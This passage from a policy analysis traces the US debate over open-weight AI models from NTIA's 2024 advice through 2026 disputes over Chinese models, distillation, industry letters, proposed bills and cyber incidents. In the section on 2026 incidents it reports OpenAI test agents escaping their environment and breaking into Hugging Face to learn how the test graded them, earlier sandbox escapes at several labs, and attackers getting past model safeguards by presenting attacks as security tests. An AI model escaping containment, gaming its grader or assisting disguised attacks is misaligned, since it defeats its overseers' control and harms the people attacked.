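| Leading closed models, as an early warning | Limited testing | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to it in one test of attacks on Chrome |
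| Automated attacks on software | Effect of open weights unclear | GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each |
| Non-experts' ability to make weapons | No help beyond the internet | Unsettled, because the studies behind the 2024 finding tested much weaker models |
| Evasion of human control | Too speculative to assess | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they ran on closed models |
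| International agreement on restrictions | Important if restrictions were to work | Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, and no agreement binds them |

The 2024 estimates of the lag were rough, so the first row doesn't prove that the lag has halved. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Hugging Face (2024) wrote that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. So far, Hugging Face's observation has held up better than Withers's suggestion.

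The evidence for a restriction is strongest on cyberattacks. Biden's order listed finding and exploiting flaws automatically as one of three dangers, and GLM-5.3 can now do some of this cheaply. Under NTIA's plan, a result like the Firefox study should have led officials to compare the model with a threshold. NTIA also wanted them to ask whether a measure elsewhere would work better before restricting it. For Firefox, faster security fixes might do more good than restricting a model that was already public.

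NTIA's conditions would fit much better if an American developer were about to publish a model far better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.3. No equivalent would yet be public, so a restriction could still work. Officials would need to know about the model before its release, which is why NTIA wanted pre-release tests.

A restriction would also have to survive in court. The NTIA thought a rule based on a model's capabilities, such as evading human control, would face fewer free-speech challenges than one aimed at expression.

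### Did NTIA follow the coalition?

The coalition got the result it wanted, but its members had asked for more. Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level". GitHub argued that the evidence did not support restrictions. Outside the coalition, Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) opposed a government role in deciding how open models should be. The NTIA rejected this hands-off approach and recommended audits, possibly compulsory, that could apply to both open and closed developers.

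Meta was more cautious than Databricks. Meta (2024) acknowledged a trade-off between risk and reward and called itself "not dogmatic" about open source. It also argued that American open models would spread American technology and values. The NTIA repeated this argument but cautioned that products built on those models might not preserve democratic values.

Those who favoured limits did not all want them immediately. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, wanted developers to begin with controlled access and publish weights only once they were confident they could manage the risks. The Johns Hopkins center considered the biological risks grave and asked the government to prepare export controls in case they became necessary, but did not propose them "today". NTIA's final advice is closer to the center's position than to Databricks's.

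OpenAI argued for the advantages of closed models, saying it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments partly because it could monitor their use of ChatGPT. NTIA also concluded from this case that hostile governments might use closed models even when open ones were available.

The influence of academic research on the NTIA is easier to trace than the coalition's. The NTIA took its central idea from the literature on marginal risk and relied on Kapoor and colleagues for several of its doubts about competition. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Johns Hopkins all accepted marginal risk too, so the idea did not belong to one side. But the coalition contributed to that literature, since employees of its members helped write the Kapoor paper.

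NTIA also had its own views. When it opened the consultation, it already described open-weight models as spreading the benefits of AI while possibly increasing the harm. In March 2024 it published a separate report on AI accountability that recommended independent audits. It presented its advice on weights as a continuation of the government's long support for wide access to digital technology.

The NTIA would probably have given much the same advice without the coalition's comments. The models of 2024 had not caused a catastrophe or clearly made one easier to cause, and even some of the most worried commenters wanted preparation before restrictions. The coalition's main contribution probably came earlier, when it published the models that gave the NTIA its examples of benefits and helped develop the method that put the burden of proof on those who wanted limits.

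### What happened to the advice in 2025?

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule consistent with NTIA's advice. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It would also have exempted any closed model less powerful than an available open-weight model.

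The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the rule's ranking of countries, which determined how many advanced AI chips they could buy. The dispute was mainly about chips. The withdrawal did little for developers of open-weight models because the rule had never covered their published weights.

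President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order, which CounselStack reproduces, telling officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them where appropriate. NTIA's report was only advice, so there was no rule to rescind, but the administration that had requested it had left office. The revocation also removed the basis for a rule the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training and safety tests. The department never finalized it, so the government lost a planned source of the evidence NTIA wanted.

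DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order. NTIA had observed in 2024 that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, and had worried that China would build on them. R1 showed that Americans might also come to depend on Chinese models, which gave supporters of open weights a new argument for encouraging American open models.

The administration took up that argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It treated open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards, and left the decision to publish weights to developers. It proposed better access to computing for startups and academics, and asked NTIA to bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models. NTIA had considered a similar policy of promotion in 2024 but had not chosen it as its main approach. The administration also asked CAISI, the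 renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

CAISI has built part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. It tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and in July 2026 it estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind a comparable American model, which is the kind of measurement NTIA had in mind. But no agency is publicly known to have adopted the rest of the plan, a list of risks with thresholds and prepared responses. The government also has not defined a class of models that developers must submit for testing before publishing the weights. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had released it, when restrictions could have little effect.

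## Did the coalition hold when Washington turned to Chinese models in 2026?

The coalition stayed united in defence of American open-weight models and recruited Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed ones. It never agreed a position on Chinese models, the ones the Trump administration was considering restricting. Startups openly opposed a ban on foreign models, but the large companies left the subject out of their joint letter. By late November the administration was declaring support for open-weight models while looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones.

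### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, introduced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 350 times as many as Llama 3 8B. Quartz (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. K3 beat both in blind tests of front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. It did so at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

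Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation. A developer can distil a closed model without its weights by sending it a huge number of requests and training its own model to imitate the answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it weakens the effect of American controls on chip exports. The White House had already complained in April about "industrial-scale" distillation in China. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy claimed in a memo that the resulting models couldn't match the originals but could imitate their results on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*.

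On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who runs that office, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". He threatened Chinese companies with sanctions or a place on the Entity List if their distillation amounted to theft, according to Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026). American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to an organisation on that list.

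China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Both statements can be true only if Chinese developers distil non-American models, such as their own.

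The timing suggests a limit on what Moonshot could have copied. Anthropic had released Fable only in June, and the export order then took it offline for nearly three weeks. If Moonshot used Fable, it probably did so late in training, to improve a model it had mostly built. Kratsios said the government has information, but outsiders can't judge from that statement how much Fable contributed to K3.

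American officials had no legal power to stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights five days later. They could punish Moonshot, or they could restrict Americans' use of K3. That restriction would be easier to enforce for K3 than for a small model. Even at one byte per weight, K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, so most users will run it in a commercial data centre, where a government can send an order. But someone planning a cyberattack could rent computers abroad.

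The export order against Anthropic was a recent precedent. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought it reasonable for the companies to worry about a similar move against open weights "given what happened to Claude Fable 5".

### Two letters in three days

The first letter came from more than 200 startups, which wrote to Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on July 22 as the Little Tech Association. They opposed an outright ban on foreign models, arguing that it would weaken American startups and create a monopoly for the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

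The better-known letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on July 24. Willison says Microsoft organised it, while Axios says Nvidia's Jensen Huang led it. Besides the arguments about competition, outside scrutiny and cyberdefence examined earlier, its signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

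They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but reject prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a short version of the marginal-risk argument and has the same timing problem.

The signatories asked the government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" deserved a targeted legal response. They thus conceded the Treasury's main complaint without accepting any limit on open weights.

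The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or foreign models. Its objection to "premature restrictions on open models" could cover a ban on K3, and officials discussing K3 that week would almost certainly have noticed the connection. But a company could sign the letter without publicly defending the use of Chinese models.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The letter had 25 signatories when it appeared on July 24 (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). They included long-standing coalition members such as Meta, IBM, a16z, Y Combinator, Hugging Face and Mozilla, and newer allies such as Palantir, which sells software to the US military. On July 27, Raymond (2026, *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*) put the number at about 50, while IT-Online printed a list of 77, a figure PPC Land misdates to July 24. Willison counted 235 on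 August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on August 3.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of July 25 and 26, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX also joined. The August list includes foreign companies such as Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Lenovo, a computer maker founded in Beijing. It does not include Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek, the Chinese developers whose models had prompted the dispute.

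OpenAI's leaders had been friendly to the letter before the company signed it. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models, more usage, that is a good thing". He said he had not been involved in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese models. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he wanted the United States to win with both open-weight and proprietary models and was "glad to see this", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

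Signing required very little of a closed developer. The signatories did not promise to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI already published some smaller models alongside their closed ones. The letter also leaves the hardest problems to "frontier-scale capability", which those companies sell. When Huang shared it, he wrote that the world needed both closed and open models at the frontier. Staying out could have looked self-interested, because Constantin had pointed out that the three leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown.

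Google and OpenAI therefore became the coalition's allies on one letter, a weaker commitment than joining it. In November a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, still listed OpenAI's executives among those who had publicly expressed scepticism about open-weight models.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Axios reported that its critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety as cover for its business. Dario Amodei responded in a post Anthropic published on July 27, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

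Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model may be one China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that don't behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, since developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

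He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he believes can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from startups and academia. Amodei thinks China would have to take part for this to work.

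Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customer control and at least some kinds of competition, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compared that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

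The dispute began with a proposal to ban Chinese models in American companies. Amodei was more explicit about that proposal than his critics were. He acknowledged that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition but still called it ineffective.

His third measure is harder for the coalition to accept. Amodei wrote that the tests should decide whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. Because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, a model with dangerous abilities would probably fail as an open release and might pass as a closed one. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). This would amount to licensing for the most capable models. Amodei's statement is accurate, since licensing would not ban open weights as a category,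 but it could keep the best of them private. Anthropic's own models would face the same tests.

### What the government did

Officials threatened a good deal of action in July but took little against published weights in the following months. On July 29, The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that some lawmakers doubted anyone could reverse the trend towards open models. By mid-November the administration had not sanctioned any Chinese AI company for distillation, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

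Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework for testing advanced models that emerged that month reportedly left out open-weight ones. If so, both the coalition and the Chinese developers escaped the measure that Amodei had wanted to apply equally to open and closed models.

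The government's firmest step against Chinese AI applied to its own computers. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. The Russian-language outlet The Insider's *Администрация Трампа собирается обязать компании США раскрывать использование китайских ИИ-моделей* adds that the government shut DeepSeek out of federal contracts. Neither report makes clear whether an agency could still run DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers. Officials had not been consistent about Chinese models. In September, Reuters had found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

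On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in other countries, Global Times reported. The rule closed a route around the chip controls, much as Amodei had urged. It may make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models, but it does not affect those they have already published.

Congress went after the customers. In April Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republicans who chair the House committees on homeland security and on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to three companies:

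- Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The company says it runs only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate.
- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool and built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.
- DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

DoorDash signed the July 24 letter, and so did SpaceX, which has since bought Anysphere. The right to use Chinese weights was a practical question for both companies.

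### The disclosure rule

On November 18 Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan told Reuters that it was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

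Most AI disclosure rules apply to developers, who know how they trained a model and what it can do, but this one would apply to users of models that others made. A customer would learn that Airbnb uses Qwen but not whether Qwen is safe, so the rule would work mainly by embarrassing companies. Moolenaar welcomed it as a step towards managing risks, which he thinks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own equipment.

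Investors who favour open weights attacked the idea on the *All-In* podcast, which Freedom Bunker quoted. David Friedberg said that efforts to "label open source" would limit liberty and create a monopoly for closed products. Chamath Palihapitiya thought the label would achieve nothing, but said he would rather publish one than go out of business. The host, Jason Calacanis, argued that a company that copies a model to its own servers controls it, and that thousands of AI systems would immediately find any backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's experiment with a tampered Qwen model, described earlier, is evidence against the claim about backdoors.

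It is hard to say how much of the government's restraint the coalition caused. The administration had favoured open models since its AI Action Plan of 2025, generally opposed new AI regulation, and did not want to provoke Beijing. Any of these might have been enough to prevent a ban. But one of the two reasons Reuters gave for the choice of disclosure was that the administration did not want to anger industry, and 270 signatures had shown how much of the industry would object.

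There is also some evidence of Huang's personal influence. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him on November 23. People familiar with the decision told Reuters that President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that connection. The episode also hurt the coalition by renewing calls in Washington for a tougher line on China and drawing attention to smuggled Nvidia chips.

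### Does the unity extend to Chinese weights?

In 2024 the coalition's main arguments were about startups, research and competition, and its opponents were mostly worried about catastrophes. Some members also raised rivalry with other countries, as when Meta told NTIA that American open models would spread American values. By 2026 that rivalry had become the coalition's central argument. The July letter has American leadership in its title, and Sacks cited K3's success in arguing against what he called "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria".

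The argument about China helped bring in companies that had no interest in publishing their best weights, because nearly everyone in the industry could agree that the United States should win. But that argument doesn't protect all open weights equally. A free Chinese model provides cheap AI for American startups as well as an American one does. If the aim is American leadership, though, every startup that builds on Kimi is a small loss, and a rule that pushes it towards Nvidia's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Glimmer helps. An official can accept the coalition's whole case for American open weights and still conclude that the government should keep Chinese ones out.

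The public positions show how little the parties had agreed about foreign models:

| Who | Open weights in general | American use of Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association, July 22 | Wrote mainly about foreign models | Against a ban |
| Signatories of the July 24 letter | Against "premature restrictions" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's leaders, July 23 and 24 | Want the United States to lead in open and closed models | No clear position on a ban |
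| Anthropic, July 27 | Against a ban on the category, but for mandatory tests of the most capable models | Against a ban, but for action on chips and distillation |
| Trump administration, November | "Strong support" | Considering a disclosure rule and tougher action |

The members also have different interests. Startups would lose most from a ban, because Chinese models are often the best ones they can download. Reuters reported that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do, so the ranking overstates Chinese models' share of business use, but startups are the kind of customer it represents.

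Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection publish American open-weight models that compete directly with Chinese ones, so a limit on Chinese weights could win them users. Nvidia's interests are mixed because it also sells chips to people who run Kimi or Qwen. None of the three is known to have called for such a limit, but they did not use the July letter to explicitly oppose one either.

Huang's latest statement, prepared for House committees in early December, leans further towards the American argument. He wrote that "open models are important to America's AI leadership" and that all Americans should share the freedom to build with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. He also wanted both open and closed AI to come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". That sounds close to Amodei's third measure, but Huang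 did not propose a law requiring the evaluation or blocking models that fail it.

Startups have noticed that their access to Chinese models depends on larger companies' standing in Washington. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator told Reuters after Huang's return that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia "could be a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights", which would hurt "little tech".

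## What did the AI incidents of 2026 do to the coalition?

The AI incidents of 2026 did not split the coalition. No member is known to have accepted a limit on American open weights because of them, and some cited the most famous one as an argument for openness. But the incidents tested the coalition only lightly. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face in July, and researchers used closed models to find October's most alarming software flaws. Attackers who used an open-weight model mostly chose a Chinese one, DeepSeek. Chinese developers outside the coalition changed their behaviour most.

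### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on one of OpenAI's GPT models and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills internally by prompting them to attempt complex attacks. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test graded them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*.

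Joshua Saxe, Meta's former AI security lead, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that models had escaped their test environment inside OpenAI twice before, and that OpenAI wrongly thought it had fixed the problem. He said Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all had similar incidents, so the carelessness was not limited to companies that sell closed models.

The attack gave supporters of open weights a useful example, because Hugging Face had analysed it with open-weight models after closed ones refused to help. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng called the attack unfortunate but was glad to have "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". He also accused closed developers of stepping up their lobbying against open-weight competitors. Within two weeks of the disclosure, OpenAI and Hugging Face had both signed the July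 letter in defence of open weights.

People who worried about open weights saw the attack as a preview of what anyone might soon be able to do. In August, AI risk experts said AI was probably months away from helping with advanced cyberattacks, and much of their fear concerned open-weight models, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, later said such models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reported.

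Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* took a neutral position. It argued that nobody, including the big companies, knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions. It added that if those companies solved the problem first, their lead of about six months would give everyone else time to prepare for dangerous open models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the idea of marginal risk, argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Making whoever runs the agents liable would suit developers of open-weight models, because a person who downloaded the weights, rather than the developer, would be responsible for the agents they ran. It would help victims less if nobody could find that person.

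### Would the new bills reach open weights?

Most of the bills that followed were about keeping AI under human control, and none is known to single out open weights. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* surveyed them in mid-September. The last column of this table is inferred from the reported provisions.

| Bill and sponsors | What it would do | Likely effect on published weights |
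|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran) | Make developers of the most powerful models able to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order it | Could amount to a ban, or have little effect, depending on which copies count |
| Frontier Act (Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan) | Require audits that vary with a company's revenue and resources, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Could cover large American developers, but could not recall copies |
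| Stop Rogue AI Act (Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler) | Ask the federal standards institute for ways to track and control AI agents | Guides organisations that run agents, whichever model they use |
| Revised AI safety bill (John Thune, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz) | Make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to reported drafts | Potentially large, if the duty covers harm from modified copies |
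| Superintelligence ban (Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar) | Permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Would apply to open and closed models alike |

The Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, was the most direct response to the break-in. Under the bill, DHS could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

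If DHS ordered the developer of an open-weight model to shut it down, the developer could delete its download page and stop running the model, but it could not shut down other people's copies. If the order covered those copies too, the developer could owe $600 million after 30 days, and few companies would publish a covered model on those terms. If the order covered only copies under the developer's control, as California's legislators decided for SB 1047's shutdown duty, every other copy would keep running.

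The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decide which companies, models and incidents it covered, so the coalition would have a second chance to protect open weights even if the bill passed Congress.

In mid-September WLRN said Congress was unlikely to do anything substantive before the midterm elections. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what kind of AI law the new majority will pursue.

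### Black October

So many serious software flaws became public in October that cybersecurity specialists called it "Black October". The most alarming were a pair known as PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, the language that runs about 70% of websites whose programming language is known. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not make it work. Sundararajan's *Black October* credits the discovery to two groups of defenders using closed models. The security company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz used in-house models.

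The flaws did less damage than people feared. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks. In the worst confirmed case, attackers took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

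Open weights had little to do with finding these flaws and, so far, probably little to do with exploiting them. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which two closed models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each adapted a working attack to a new target within seven hours, while three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed. This was one security company's test on one target. Hacktron also says that nearly every recent high-profile exploit came from researchers with access to leading closed models, but criminals, unlike researchers, usually don't publish their successes.

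Open weights may matter more in the aftermath. Some organisations leave known flaws unpatched for longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. An open-weight model that can do what Mythos 5.1 did in October could therefore be released while many websites still run old versions of PHP.

Criminals also used closed models directly. Hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company, according to a report in The Information cited by Mother Jones. The hackers apparently got past some safeguards by disguising the attacks as work in a harmless test environment.

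### DeepSeek in 14 countries

The autumn's strongest evidence against open weights came from CrowdStrike, an American security company. On October 29 it reported that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers' activity inside nine organisations and estimated that they had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

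Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important points. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reported that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said hackers typing by hand managed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

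But attackers could have used DeepSeek without its published weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, as closed developers do. Vapor Panda may have saved money by running models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. ARTEX can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes. In another ARTEX campaign, attackers stole paying customers' access keys and used them to run hosted models.

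The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems. DeepSeek's Flash models led because they were capable, cheap and put up little resistance when an attacker presented the work as a security test, according to the FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). A closed developer could sell a model that was just as cheap and compliant, but public weights add privacy and the freedom to modify the model. Researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 said Chinese hackers liked being able to customise DeepSeek, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The researchers also found a group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems.

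The attacks show that models with public weights are now useful to professional spies, but they don't show that keeping the weights private would have stopped this group. Private weights might have made the campaign more expensive or easier for DeepSeek to detect. The free publication of ARTEX probably mattered more. Its developer removed the original code on October 8, nine days before Vapor Panda began using it, but other people had already copied it.

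Officials were less careful about what caused the incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in a cyberattack that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). He gave no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reviewed October's incidents, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI.

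On November 20 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published a report on the investigation they opened in April. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But the report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen had concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance.

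That is good for Nvidia, Meta and anyone else who publishes American weights, but worse for startups that build on Qwen or Kimi, especially if they sell to the government. Even committed defenders of openness readily accept the distinction. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a libertarian paper, rejected the idea that open models are inherently dangerous but said there may be valid concerns about using Chinese ones in certain infrastructure.

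### What Nathan Lambert took back

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and author of the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the best-known advocates of open models and has examined his own position in public more carefully than most. In April, after Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, he attacked what he saw as scaremongering about open models in his article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He expected the best open models to fall further behind closed ones, and called the usual delay of 6 to 18 months before open models caught up "a total blessing". Britain's testers have since measured shorter delays for cyber abilities.

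In early October he went further, concluding that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached roughly the same abilities, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a leak would have increased cyber incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than creating a new kind of danger. He also said that his opponents had made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

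After the October disclosures, Lambert recorded a podcast with Florian Brand on October 25 about whether they had been wrong. Five days later he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), in which he withdrew the word "fine". He now thought it undersold a period of turbulence in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not collapse.

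He said he "largely" stood by his earlier argument and still considered some of the warnings about Mythos exaggerated, such as a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox study, for example, an attacker would still need to get victims to visit a malicious page. But he wrote that he was nervous and not a cybersecurity expert. He worried about the line between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure "actually going down".

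Lambert's original test was weaker than he suggested. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders had used the best closed models in that time to find and fix flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same abilities before those repairs. The October disclosures are also poor evidence against him, since they came mostly from closed models. Taking back "fine" is the most open sign of doubt from a prominent supporter of open weights during the year, but it is not defection, which would mean accepting a limit on publication that he had opposed.

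### Chinese developers hold back

Chinese developers made larger changes than anyone in the coalition. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

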